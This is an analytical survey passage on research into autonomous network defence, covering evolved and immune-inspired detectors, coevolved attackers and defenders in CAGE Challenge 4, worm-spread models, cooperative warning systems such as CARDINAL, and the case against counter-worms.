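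Crossover exchanges branches between two such trees. If the port test from the second agent replaced the address test in the first, the child would warn about every routing update, whatever its destination. Most such exchanges would probably be useless, and selection has to find the few useful ones.

A layer of software beneath the agents would supply the values that the trees use, such as a packet's destination or the average processor load. Evolution would then only have to combine these values, not produce a way to read packets.

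Crosbie and Spafford's fitness function relied partly on a human operator, who would present harmless and intrusive traffic during training and tell the agents how close their behaviour came to what was wanted. This lets an organisation train agents for its own worst threats, but it is slow. Breeding a population of 100 programs for 50 generations requires 5,000 evaluations, which would take an operator about 83 hours at one minute each. Automatic scoring against labelled traffic would be faster, but the agents would learn any errors in the labels.

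Cooperation makes the scoring even harder. In the worked example of the protected file server, one agent reacts to file access requests, which occur all day. If it were scored alone, it would look like a source of false alarms, and selection would remove it. It is useful only when other agents combine its warnings with their own, so the search would have to score whole teams and then find a way to divide the credit among their members.

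Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Mark Crosbie* lists two papers that followed this untested proposal, one on applying genetic programming to intrusion detection (1995) and one on evolving programs that respond to events (1996).

### The Air Force agents that look for a better view

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked on how agents should behave and where in a network to place them. Eric Holloway's system SOMAS (Self Organized Multi Agent Swarms) used a multi-objective genetic algorithm to evolve rules mapping what an agent sensed to what it did. The agents could move, act against an attacker, and create or delete other agents. Simulated attackers could steal or corrupt data, take over machines and flood them with traffic. According to Wilson, the simulation's main weakness was its rudimentary model of network layout and traffic routing.

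Two later master's theses use agents that examine flows, because a detector on a fast network can inspect the full contents of only a small sample of packets. A flood of traffic from many sources may be obvious near its target but look like an ordinary connection near any one source. The agents therefore need good positions in the network, and the best position depends on the attack.

Hancock (2011), in *A Multi Agent System for Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, used a "reputation" score to find informative places in the network. The score measured how well an agent could classify traffic from its current position. Reputation usually refers to whether an agent can be trusted, but here the designers trusted every agent completely. A central controller kept the scores and told agents in poor positions to move. In one version the scores also decayed over time, which pushed agents to keep looking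 for more informative places.

Hancock ran teams of two, three and four agents in a simulated network, 30 times each. For some team sizes and observation periods, agents that moved were significantly more accurate than randomly placed stationary agents, with gains of 3.6 to 11.6 percent. He then built a more realistic simulation called MFIRE, with communication failures and a wider range of attacks. He evaluated it only qualitatively, and it didn't yet have a working classifier.

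In MFIRE-2, Wilson gave each agent a support vector machine to decide whether an attack was under way. His simulated attackers flooded targets, scanned for weaknesses and released worms amid ordinary internet traffic. He tested the reputation method with four and with eight agents and found it significantly better than leaving the agents in place.

The comparison with stationary agents is reasonable but favours the moving agents, because an administrator would put four detectors at busy junctions rather than place them at random. Neither thesis's main comparison shows whether moving agents would beat that arrangement. Wilson also said he wanted to measure the improvement due to movement, not to reach the highest possible accuracy. The same simulator produced the attacks used to train and test the agents, so their accuracy against real attackers is unknown.

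The gains also provide little evidence about evolution, because they came from a controller that followed a fixed procedure for moving agents. Wilson built a second version without central control, in which evolutionary search tuned how agents classified traffic and when they moved, but he tested it only for basic functionality.

### Immune-inspired detectors

Negative selection is a much simpler way to produce detectors modelled on the immune system, and it needs no examples of attacks. It imitates the way the body removes immune cells that would react to its own tissue. A program generates random patterns, discards any that match records of normal behaviour, and keeps the rest as detectors. Anything that later matches a detector is considered suspicious.

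Suppose that eight bits (zeros and ones) describe a packet, and that two patterns match if they agree in at least seven places. If 00001111 is normal, the program discards the candidate 00001110 because the two agree in seven places. It keeps 11001100 as a detector because it agrees with the normal pattern in only four. That detector will later flag a packet such as 11001101.

Harmer, Williams and colleagues (2002), in *An Artificial Immune System Architecture for Computer Security Applications*, used 320 bits to describe 29 fields of a network packet. The method guarantees that no detector will flag the normal behaviour in the records, as long as normal behaviour stays the same. When staff install a new program, its traffic may match a detector and raise a false alarm.

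The chance that a set of detectors misses an attack is easy to calculate if each has the same chance p of matching it and their matches are independent:

chance of a miss = (1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the number of detectors. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching, 3,000 detectors miss about 5% of attacks.

The difficulty is making the detectors. A candidate has to avoid every normal pattern. If there are S distinct normal patterns, and a candidate has the same chance p of matching each of them, it survives with a probability of (1 − p)ˢ. The program must therefore generate about

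N ÷ (1 − p)ˢ

candidates. This number grows exponentially with the variety of normal behaviour, which is the main objection to negative selection on large networks. The first two rows below show the effect of doubling that variety:

| Chance that a detector matches a pattern | Normal patterns | Detectors needed to miss 5% of attacks | Candidates to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 450,000 |
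| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 66 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 81,000 |

The reply in the last row is that designers can make each detector narrower as normal behaviour becomes more varied. Far fewer candidates then fail, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of normal patterns. However, this requires storing ten times as many detectors and comparing each of them with every event.

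Harmer and colleagues faced a similar problem with virus signatures 16 bytes long. A computer generating one string of this length every microsecond would need about 10²⁵ years to produce them all. They proposed using broad detectors that each match many different strings, and spreading the generation and storage of detectors over many machines. Both measures have drawbacks. Broad detectors, for example, are more likely to match something normal, so the program has to discard more of them.

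Spreading the detectors across machines delays recognition. If 100 machines share the 30,000 narrow detectors equally, each has 300, and an attack on one machine has a 97% chance of escaping them. After visiting ten machines, the attack still has a 74% chance of being undetected. Copying the whole set to every machine avoids the delay but no longer saves storage.

The formula also overestimates how well detectors catch attacks that resemble normal behaviour. In the eight-bit example, nine possible detectors would match an attack with the pattern 00001110, but the single normal pattern 00001111 eliminates two of them. Other normal patterns close to the attack would eliminate more, and if an intruder imitates ordinary traffic closely enough, there may be no possible detector left to match the attack.

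Harmer and colleagues tested a prototype on file-infecting viruses and network intrusions, and concluded that the results supported their approach. The network part examined packets one at a time. They recognised that this would not be enough, because so much harmless traffic looks odd that a defence reacting to every alert would in effect launch a denial-of-service attack on its own organisation. The program meant to combine the alerts did not exist yet.

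### Evolved settings on 16 computers

Evolution can also change the computers that an attacker is trying to enter. Organisations like to configure their computers identically to make them easier to maintain, but an attack that works on one then works on all of them. Researchers at Wake Forest University used a genetic algorithm to make the computers safer and more varied.

In this method, a machine's configuration is the candidate, and each setting is one of its traits. Digital ants carry good configurations between machines, and crossover and mutation produce new ones. Because a machine's configuration can keep changing, an intruder's earlier map of the network may be out of date.

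Wake Forest tried this on 16 computers running Ubuntu Linux in DETER. Fink and Oehmen describe the eleven settings that the algorithm could change:

| Settings that affect security | Settings that only add variety |
|---|---|
| File permissions | Login banner |
| File ownership | TCP buffer |
| A back door using the program netcat | Maximum file setting |
| More than one account with full administrator rights | Maximum number of open files |
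| Password strength | Limits on processes |
| | Port range |

A remote server scored each configuration for vulnerability, and this score was the fitness function. All 16 machines began with the same poor configuration. Within 120 rounds, the average vulnerability had fallen, and the machines had become more different from one another and from their earlier states. Fink and Oehmen called the final configurations diverse yet uniformly secure.

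The experiment shows that the software could change the settings of running computers and that the search could lower the server's score, but nobody attacked the machines, so it doesn't show that they had become harder to break into. The score could fall only when the search fixed weaknesses that the score's designers already knew about. An administrator with the same list of weaknesses could have closed the back door, removed the extra accounts and corrected the other three settings in a few minutes, or written a script to do so on all 16 machines. To justify an evolutionary search, the experiment would have needed settings that interact in ways people can't easily work out.

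A similar objection applies to the gain in diversity. Because the five security settings converged on safe values, most of the remaining variety must have come from the other six, which Fink and Oehmen say had no effect on security. A different login banner may briefly confuse an intruder, but it will not stop an attack on a flaw that all the machines share.

Mutation carries its own risk on working computers. If each of a machine's five security settings had a 5% chance of mutating in a round, about a quarter of the machines would have at least one setting changed each round. Some of those changes would reopen a security hole unless the server scored each new configuration before a machine adopted it. The server is also a single point of failure, which distributed defences were meant to avoid, because an intruder who controlled it could lead all the machines towards weak settings.

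Fink and Oehmen planned to enter the genetic algorithm in Wake Forest's annual hacking contest that autumn, where defending against human opponents would be a better test. The contest's earlier results had supplied the eleven settings. Fink and Oehmen finished their report on 30 September 2012, before the algorithm could take part.

### When attackers evolve too

All the searches described so far scored their candidates against fixed traffic, attacks or lists of weaknesses, but a real attacker reacts to the defence. Coevolution imitates this by running two searches at once, one that evolves attackers and one that evolves defenders. Each candidate's fitness depends on how well it performs against the current members of the other population.

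This can make both sides cycle through the same strategies. For example, suppose a defender can closely watch either logins or server traffic, but not both. If most attackers exploit the server, defenders that watch it score well and take over the population. Attackers that steal passwords then have an advantage and multiply, so defenders switch to watching logins, and the server becomes the easy target again. Both populations keep adapting, but the defenders may be no better after 40 generations than they were at the start.

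An archive of past attackers can help keep defenders from losing the ability to stop old attacks. Each new generation of defenders is tested against the best attackers of earlier generations as well as current ones, so defenders that can no longer stop the old attackers score worse. The extra contests take time, and in a large simulation they may need a lot of computation.

Early researchers mainly showed that coevolution was feasible for network defence. In *Coevolutionary Agent-Based Network Defense Lightweight Event System (CANDLES)*, Rush, Tauritz and Kent (2015) bred attack and defence strategies in an abstract network simulation. They analysed the results qualitatively, as a proof of concept, so they gave no figure for how much better a coevolved defence would be.

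O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) presented RIVALS, a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for studying such arms races. In a 2017 experiment listed by CPS-VO, members of the same group tested several coevolutionary algorithms, including some with archives, on three network layouts. They scored both sides on whether they achieved their aims and on the resources they used. They still got good results without a guarantee of steady improvement, which suggests that an archive is not always worth using.

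Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), also at MIT, report more detailed results in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. They used the fourth CAGE Challenge, a simulated network in which a team of five defending agents protects a military mission. The defenders can monitor and analyse machines, set up decoys, remove an intruder, restore a machine, and block or allow traffic. They lose points whenever simulated users cannot work, whether the attacker or the defence caused the interruption, so the best possible score is 0 and a defender that blocks everything will do badly.

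Hemberg and colleagues compared two ways of describing an agent. In the first, a table gives the probability of each action in each situation, and evolution adjusts the probabilities. In the second, evolution assembles a short program from permitted pieces, such as "if there are more than two connections, block traffic". The programs scored best. They improved further when the researchers gave them more things to measure, such as the number of files belonging to users, even though this increased the number of possible programs to search.

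Each population had only ten members. When only one side evolved, it faced a fixed opponent. In coevolution, every attacker met every defender, giving 100 pairings per generation. The researchers repeated each experiment six times. With all their methods, coevolution lowered both sides' peak scores and made their scores fluctuate. In one version, there were signs that the two sides rose and fell in turn.

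Defenders' scores also fall when the attackers get stronger, so the lower scores do not mean that coevolution produced worse defenders. Against the fixed attacker, populations of randomly generated defenders always included one with the perfect score of 0, so that attacker was too weak a test to separate good defenders from lucky ones. In one of the coevolved versions, defenders rarely reached 0.

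Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test both kinds of defender against attackers that neither had met, which they would have to do to find out which training was better. The contests also lasted only 75 steps, and agents on the same team could not message one another.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Random mutation is an inefficient way to improve a program because most random changes break it. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to propose the changes instead. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, established the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two parts. A language model receives some of the better programs, plus any advice from the user, and writes modified versions. An ordinary program then runs and scores each version, and selection works as before.

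Evolutionary coding agents have spread quickly. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) names seven open-source frameworks. Its list of applications includes compilers, computer architecture, cosmology and the design of swarm algorithms, but not network defence.

Hemberg and colleagues tried it there with two small or older models, GPT-3.5 and Phi-4. Their results depended heavily on the instructions. When they only gave the model a program and asked for a mutated one, it tended to call functions that did not exist. Adding the list of permitted pieces improved the syntax, but the model made only trivial changes. When asked to expand the code, it added conditions that made little sense together. The changes became reasonable once they also told the model to consider itself a cyber security expert.

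| Model | Valid mutations | Invalid mutations | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4,201 | 351 | 92% |
| Phi-4 | 263 | 3 | 99% |

A mutation is valid if the simulation can use it, but it may still make the agent worse. Attackers evolved with GPT-3.5 against a fixed defence scored lower than those evolved with random mutation. In coevolution, both attackers and defenders scored lower with GPT-3.5. The two methods tied only for the best defenders against the fixed attacker, where even random candidates could get the perfect score.

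These results are weak evidence of what current models could do, because GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared. They show, however, that a high share of valid code is a poor sign of progress. A convincing test would give both methods the same amount of computation, then run the evolved defenders on networks and against attackers that were not used in the search.

If a stronger model did produce better defenders, they would take little computing power to run, because the model is needed only during the search. The search produces a short, ordinary program that can run on every machine in a network and react without waiting for a language model. An administrator can read the program before anyone installs it.

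## Can autonomous software stop a worm in time?

How quickly a defence reacts matters most against a worm. A person breaking into a network by hand may take days to explore it, but the fastest worms have reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within minutes.

### How fast a worm spreads

The simplest model of a worm comes from the study of infectious diseases. It assumes that infected machines pick their targets at random and never recover:

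di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and di/dt is how fast this share grows. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. At first nearly all of the machines reached are uninfected, so the infection spreads exponentially. Later, most of them are already infected, and growth slows.

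For a worm that tries random internet addresses,

β = probes per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 2³²

because the older address system, IPv4, has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses.

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Two years later Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, modelled a similar worm that sends 10 probes a second. Each infected machine then finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and the number of infections doubles every 14. If the worm starts on a single machine, the equation gives:

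| Time since release | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 0.006% |
| 2 hours | 420 | 0.1% |
| 3 hours | 8,300 | 2% |
| 4 hours | 118,000 | 33% |
| 5 hours | 327,000 | 91% |

If a defender notices the worm after three hours, 98% of the machines are still uninfected, but there is only an hour or two left to save them. The real Code Red spread more slowly, peaking at a little over 2,000 new infections a minute, compared with about 4,500 under these settings.

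Chance also matters, because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early will spread through the rest sooner. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each starting with more than one infected machine. After four hours the worm had reached 55% of its targets on average, but in the fastest 5% of simulations it had reached at least 80%. The researchers therefore judged defences by how well they handled an unusually fast outbreak rather than an average one.

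SQL Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, according to *Cooperative Automated worm Response and Detection ImmuNe ALgorithm(CARDINAL)* (Kim, Wilson and colleagues, 2005). Starting from one machine, a worm would have to double about every 30 seconds to infect 90% of 100,000 machines in that time. An administrator who took five minutes to read and understand the first alert would then face about a thousand infected machines.

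### How quickly a defence has to react

Repairing vulnerable machines is usually too slow to stop an outbreak. Most of Code Red's targets kept the flaw it exploited for 16 days, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Moore and colleagues therefore studied containment, which blocks the worm's traffic and leaves the repairs for later. They define reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, spread the warning and start blocking.

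One way to contain a worm is to block all traffic from the addresses of infected machines, which means detecting each new infection separately. In the Code Red model, an infected machine finds a victim about every 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each infected machine sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The simulations gave the same 20-minute limit.

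The alternative is a filter that recognises the worm's own data. A single signature stops every copy, including those on machines nobody has identified yet. In simulation, this method contained Code Red with a reaction time of up to two hours, by which time the worm would have only a few hundred copies.

| Worm's probes per second | Longest reaction time when blocking addresses | Longest reaction time when filtering content |
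|---|---|---|
| 10 (limit of 1% infected) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 (limit of 10% infected) | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | – | 2 minutes |

Moore and colleagues give 18 minutes as the deadline for limiting infection to 10% of targets in one place and to 1% in another. The equation supports 10%, because a worm that started on one machine would already have infected about 2% of its targets by then. It also suggests that address blocking would have to work within about two minutes against the faster worm, not three.

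These times are also optimistic, because they assume that every uninfected machine takes part and learns of the worm at the same moment. In PNNL's test, the digital ants matched all the fragments of one planted file within 35 seconds, but under the design a person must then investigate. Against a worm that sends 1,000 probes a second, that person would have less than a minute and a half to do so.

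### Filtering nearly every path

In practice only some networks would install the filters. To find out which ones matter, Moore and colleagues rebuilt the internet's routes as they were on the morning Code Red began to spread. Their map had 11,582 autonomous systems, which are networks or groups of networks under one administration, such as an internet provider's. With a reaction time of two hours, they found:

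| Who filters | Share of paths between vulnerable machines that the filters cover | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customer networks in 75% of autonomous systems | 74.6% | more than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected providers | 95.0% | less than half |
| The 40 best-connected providers | 98.2% | less than 5% |

Big providers are good places for filters because they carry other networks' traffic as well as their own. A filter on a customer's network screens only the traffic that enters or leaves that network.

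Even very small gaps in filtering let a fast worm spread. With filters at the 100 best-connected providers, a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of its targets, however quickly the defence reacted. The filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but on the remaining 1.1% the worm spreads like one sending 1.1 probes a second. At that rate, the number of infections doubles about every two hours and grows almost 3,000-fold in a day.

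Defences that restrain infected machines depend even more on participation. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a limit on how many connections a machine can open. The worm slows by a factor of only two if half of all machines have the limit, and by a factor of ten if 90% do. The limit also gives the machine's owner no advantage, because it protects only other people's machines.

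Brumley and colleagues preferred to combine two other measures. The first makes each machine harder to attack, for instance by randomising its memory layout so that most attempts fail. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the contact rate falls to a hundredth, and a worm that doubled every 30 seconds would double every 50 minutes. The second uses this extra time to create and distribute a filter or patch automatically. They concluded that the combination could stop even worms that carry a list of their targets. The worm slows this much only if every vulnerable machine has the protection, since unprotected machines become infected at the old speed and then attack the rest.

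### How CARDINAL decides whom to warn

A detector on one machine has only its own observations. If agents on many machines share warnings, some can block a worm before it reaches them. Sending a warning is easier and quicker than deciding whether to believe one. If each agent warned nine others and they did the same, six rounds of messages could reach half a million machines, provided that few received the warning twice.

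CARDINAL is a design for making this decision, modelled on the T cells of the immune system. Kim and colleagues gave its programs and data biological names:

| Name | Role in the software |
|---|---|
| Dendritic cell | Collects data and symptoms, and rates the threat |
| Naive T cell | Stores one attack signature and three running totals |
| Cytotoxic T cell | Takes strong action |
| Th2 cell | Takes mild action |
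| Th1 cell | Supports a cytotoxic T cell that has the same signature |
| Clones of a T cell | The number of other machines to warn |

The process begins with symptoms such as a heavy processor load, a saturated connection or an unusual number of e-mails. A dendritic cell rates the severity of the apparent attack and the certainty of the evidence, then passes on both ratings with a signature of the suspicious data.

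A naive T cell with that signature adds up the ratings over time. Evidence of a severe attack raises its cytotoxic total if the evidence is certain, or its Th1 total if it is less certain. Evidence of a minor attack raises its Th2 total. When a total passes its threshold, the cell turns into the corresponding type. A cytotoxic T cell can block a port, delete e-mails or drop packets. A Th2 cell might only write a log entry or limit the connection rate, so a mistake does little harm.

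Before acting, the machine compares its own T cells with those received from other machines. It keeps a response if its own evidence is strong or if enough other machines report the same signature. It then raises the number of machines to warn if infections are growing at least as fast as the warnings, and lowers it otherwise.

A machine may also receive a warning about an attack it has not detected. It then reduces the number of further machines to warn. If that number is still above zero, the machine creates a naive T cell with lower thresholds, so that it will react sooner if the attack arrives. Finally, the machine carries out its own responses and sends its warnings to randomly chosen peers.

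Kim and colleagues called this a blueprint and were still building a simulation, so they reported no results. They also assumed that a worm always has the same signature. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* describes CARDINAL as one layer of a larger immune-inspired system. That larger system would have to supply the danger ratings, and CARDINAL's decisions would depend on their accuracy.

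In a later doctoral thesis, *CARDINAL-Vanilla*, Scully (2016) adapted the design for industrial networks and measured how well it spread protection between machines on virtual and real networks. Its method of sending out protective modules scored significantly worse than a nearly optimal method he had engineered for comparison. He judged the gap unimportant in practice and noted that the engineered method could not be applied directly to a real system. But he also wanted to reduce the software's memory use, which is a serious drawback on old industrial equipment.

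### How sharing spreads false alarms

A false alarm on a machine that works alone causes one wrong response, but when agents cooperate, other machines may copy the mistake. Kim and colleagues recognised this danger and warned that disconnecting healthy machines could do as much damage as the worm.

CARDINAL limits false alarms by letting unconfirmed warnings die out, but they can reach many machines first. Suppose a machine wrongly warns eight others, and each machine without symptoms warns half as many machines as the one that warned it. The eight machines each warn four more, those each warn two, and those each warn one. The false alarm has then caused 8 + 32 + 64 + 64 = 168 warnings, although no other machine found anything wrong. It also leaves many of them with lower thresholds, so the next harmless oddity is more likely to set off a response.

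If some of these machines find a matching symptom, the alarm may not die out. A software update can make hundreds of computers busy at the same time, and each would seem to confirm the others' warnings. The alarm grows whenever each accepted warning leads, on average, to more than one other, just as a worm grows when each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other.

A worm could also make infected machines send false alarms. *Phagocytes* (2011), a design for peer-to-peer networks, guards against this by having each defending agent forward a warning only when more than a set number of its neighbours have reported the worm. If an agent detects an infection itself, it warns its neighbours at once, cuts its own connections to the infected machine and asks that machine to cut its others. The request may not work, because a worm that controls the machine could ignore it.

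Waiting for agreement can be very effective if the mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent listens to nine others, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any given minute:

| Alarms required in the same minute | False responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 125 a day |
| 2 | about 5 a day |
| 3 | about one every 9 days |

If they share a cause, such as the software update, all nine may raise the alarm together, so requiring three alarms adds almost no protection against false alarms. A higher threshold also gives the worm more time to spread.

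### A cooperative defence without biology

In *Microscopic Simulation of a Group Defense Strategy*, Briesemeister and Porras built a cooperative defence from ordinary network controls. Each local network's router lets each machine contact at most 10 different addresses a second. A machine that tries to exceed this limit may have a worm, so the router drops the extra packets and alerts nine other routers.

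Each router keeps an alert level, which rises by 3 with each alert and falls by 1 every second. The router starts filtering the worm's traffic when the level reaches a threshold and stops when the level has fallen to zero. With a threshold of 6, two alerts in the same second trigger the filter. If alerts arrive one second apart, the third one triggers it.

After sending an alert, a router waits three seconds before it can send another. By then its previous alert has faded, so a single network with a faulty machine cannot push the others over the threshold. Alerts fade like digital pheromone, and routers exchange them the way Crosbie and Spafford's agents broadcast to each other, but the rules are simple enough for an engineer to check on paper.

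The simulated network had 1,000 vulnerable machines in 100 local networks. When the routers only limited connections, the worm slowed but eventually infected every machine. When they also shared alerts and filtered, many machines escaped infection by worms that sent 100 or 1,000 probes a second. Lower thresholds saved more machines because the routers reacted sooner, but Briesemeister and Porras expected higher thresholds to resist false alarms better.

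The defence did worse against the slowest worm, which sent 10 probes a second and so only occasionally set off an alert. Many routers began filtering only after about 80 seconds, when the worm was already inside their networks. The simulation used only 65,536 addresses, so even this worm would hit a vulnerable machine every 6.6 seconds and, according to the epidemic equation, infect half of all vulnerable machines in about 45 seconds.

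The simulation also assumed that a filter blocks all of the worm's packets once it is on. Briesemeister and Porras suggested building the filter from the port, protocol and packet size of the traffic that exceeded the limit. Such a filter would work against Slammer, which sent nearly identical packets to one port. A worm whose packets vary would need a broader filter, which would block more legitimate traffic.

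CARDINAL can choose between strong and mild responses, whereas these routers only switch a filter on or off. The evidence for the simpler router design is better, because its inventors simulated it against worms of several speeds and showed where it fails.

### Racing a worm with a counter-worm

*Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) distinguishes passive defences, which block or slow a worm, from active ones, which patch machines or remove infections. A counter-worm is an active defence that spreads by itself. In *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam studied defences that patch uninfected machines, remove the worm from infected ones or isolate them. They proved that these approaches can be strictly ranked by their strength against a worm.

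The weakest kind of counter-worm in the following comparison only patches machines that the worm has not reached yet. If both programs search equally fast,

growth of worm = β × infected machines × untouched share

growth of counter-worm = β × patched machines × untouched share

The worm and counter-worm populations grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes. If a defender releases one counter-worm when the worm has infected 1,000 machines, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1, and the counter-worm saves about 299 of the 299,000 machines still untouched.

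Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work*, simulated this race with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released one counter-worm when the worm had infected 30 machines, which is an extremely early warning. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the machines, close to the one in 31 (about 3%) that the fixed ratio predicts. When they released both at the same moment, the counter-worm was expected to save half.

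A counter-worm that also removes infections does better, because it can take over machines that the worm already has. The share of machines that the worm infects at some point is then

1 − ln(r) ÷ (r − 1)

where r is 1 plus the number of infected machines per copy of the counter-worm at its release. This formula applies if both programs search equally fast and start with a small part of a large population. Against 1,000 infected machines, the two kinds of counter-worm compare as follows:

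| Copies of the counter-worm at release | Machines the worm infects if the counter-worm only patches | Machines the worm infects at some point if the counter-worm also removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 91% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 5% |

Removal eventually clears every machine in this model, but it may come too late. With 300,000 vulnerable machines and a single counter-worm, 94% are infected at the peak, and the worm could steal or destroy their data before it is removed.

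Starting with more copies helps a great deal, but a defender needs access to 10,000 machines to start 10,000 copies. A defender with that much access could use those machines to send out patches instead.

In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy simulated a counter-worm that removes infections in a network of 1,000 machines. When both programs started together and searched equally fast, the worm infected up to 35% of the machines, close to the 31% in the table. Doubling the counter-worm's speed cut this to 2%. Extra speed helps at every step, whereas starting the counter-worm from more points helps only at the release.

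Speed can make up for a late start. If a worm has already infected 1,000 of 300,000 machines, a single counter-worm that only patches would save about 20% of the remaining machines at twice the worm's speed, and about 80% at three times.

The worm's author can use the same techniques, though. In one of Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's experiments, a counter-worm that searched mostly within its own local network limited a randomly searching worm to 2.2% of the machines. When the worm searched locally half the time, it infected at least 80%. Weaver and Ellis therefore compared worms and counter-worms of equal speed.

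A counter-worm also adds traffic. Nicol and Liljenstam measured the total bandwidth used by both sides and the peak scanning rate on the network. In the race, if both programs send 10 probes a second from each machine and never stop, 360,000 machines will end up sending 3.6 million probes a second, whichever program each machine has. The counter-worm protects some machines but doesn't reduce this traffic. It could stop scanning after a time, but if it stops too early, it leaves machines for the worm to infect.

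### Weaver and Ellis's case against counter-worms

Weaver and Ellis object not just that a counter-worm can lose the race, but also that it has trouble getting into machines that are already infected, because attackers commonly close the flaw they used to keep rivals out. Sometimes the infection itself blocks a second attack, as when Slammer took over the vulnerable program and never returned control to it. If the counter-worm cannot get in, it cannot remove the infection as the model assumes, and can only compete for machines that are not yet infected.

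A counter-worm fast enough to help would have to start automatically, so a false alarm could release one. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. Even after a correct alarm, the counter-worm's traffic could do harm. Welchia, a 2003 counter-worm, disrupted networks more than the worm it was removing.

A counter-worm is also hard to confine to the network it is meant to protect. A proposal called Nematodes would give it a map of the addresses it may attack, but different organisations use the same private addresses internally. If an infected laptop moves to another organisation's network, the map may match that network too, and the counter-worm would attack machines whose owner never agreed to it. Entering those machines without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention.

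Weaver and Ellis recommended patch management instead. Each machine runs a small program that accepts updates and filters from its administrator, and the network refuses connections from machines without it. The administrator knows exactly which machines will receive a patch and can test it first. The system can also reach its machines faster than a worm can, since it has a list of them and doesn't need to search.

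Patch management cannot reliably repair an infected machine either, because malware often disables protective software. It also cannot close the flaw until somebody has written a patch, which usually takes days, according to Moore and colleagues. A counter-worm meant to close the flaw has to wait for a patch too. Patch management can at least distribute a temporary filter in the meantime.

The best reply comes from *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, which suggests using active defences only on dedicated networks that a company or government agency owns. This removes most of the legal difficulty and makes the damage from a mistake easier to limit. Weaver and Ellis answer that an owner who can prepare machines for a counter-worm can just as well install patch management on them.

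Their answer is convincing for machines the owner knows about. A large network may also contain forgotten servers and devices that cannot run the patching program, and a counter-worm might find and fix some of them. But a scanner on one trusted machine could also look for them without copying itself, and staff could then isolate or repair what it found. A counter-worm would be worth its risks only if staff could not reach the machines in time any other way, for example because the attacking worm had split the network. The owner would also have to be certain that the counter-worm could not leave the network.

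### When the worm does not stay the same

The models above describe a worm that always breaks in the same way. By 2026, researchers were also studying AI-directed worms, which could adapt to the machines they encounter. This would change several of the models' assumptions.

In the equation, a fixed number of machines, N, share one flaw, and a patched machine is safe for good. If a worm could use different weaknesses on different machines, the number of vulnerable machines would no longer be fixed. More machines would be vulnerable, and a patch for one weakness would protect only some of them. A counter-worm that patched a single weakness would no longer protect a machine permanently.

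Signatures would also become less useful. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if every copy of a worm looked different, content filtering would work no better than blocking addresses. For a worm as fast as Code Red, the time to react would then shrink from two hours to 20 minutes, and the defence would have to identify each infected machine separately. This would also undermine CARDINAL, because its machines confirm one another's warnings by comparing signatures.

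The contact rate could rise or fall. Running an AI model takes time and computing power, so a worm that relied on one might make far fewer attempts than Slammer did, but it could still spread quickly if a larger share succeeded. Making few attempts would also keep it below limits such as Briesemeister and Porras's 10 addresses a second, so the defence might lose much of the extra time before detecting the worm.

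Defenders could use AI models to write patches and filters faster, which would shorten the slowest part of the response. A worm's author can release it without testing, but defenders would still need to test a patch before installing it on thousands of machines.

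## Do trained and language-model agents defend networks better?

Over the past five years, reinforcement learning has become the main way to build software that chooses its own response to an intrusion, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. Digital ants follow rules that people wrote, and a genetic algorithm scores a whole rule or program before keeping or discarding it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts an agent's behaviour based on the rewards that follow its actions. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each situation. If isolating a machine tends to lead to smaller losses than usual, training makes the agent more likely to isolate machines in similar situations.

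The agents need a great deal of practice. They learn in simulators because an untrained agent can't be allowed to practise on a working network under attack. According to a comment in the training code of KEEP, a well-known trained defender, its policy stops improving after about 50,000 episodes, or 25 million simulated steps at 500 steps per episode.

A language-model agent can start without such practice. The software around the model describes the latest alerts in words, lists the permitted actions and turns the model's reply into a command. The model can also give a reason for its choice. *COHORT* (2026) presents these explanations and easier transfer to unfamiliar networks as the advantages of language models over reinforcement learning.

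### The network in CAGE Challenge 4

Researchers usually test teams of trained defenders in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the simulation in which Hemberg and colleagues evolved their agents. TTCP, a military research partnership, ran it as a competition in 2024.

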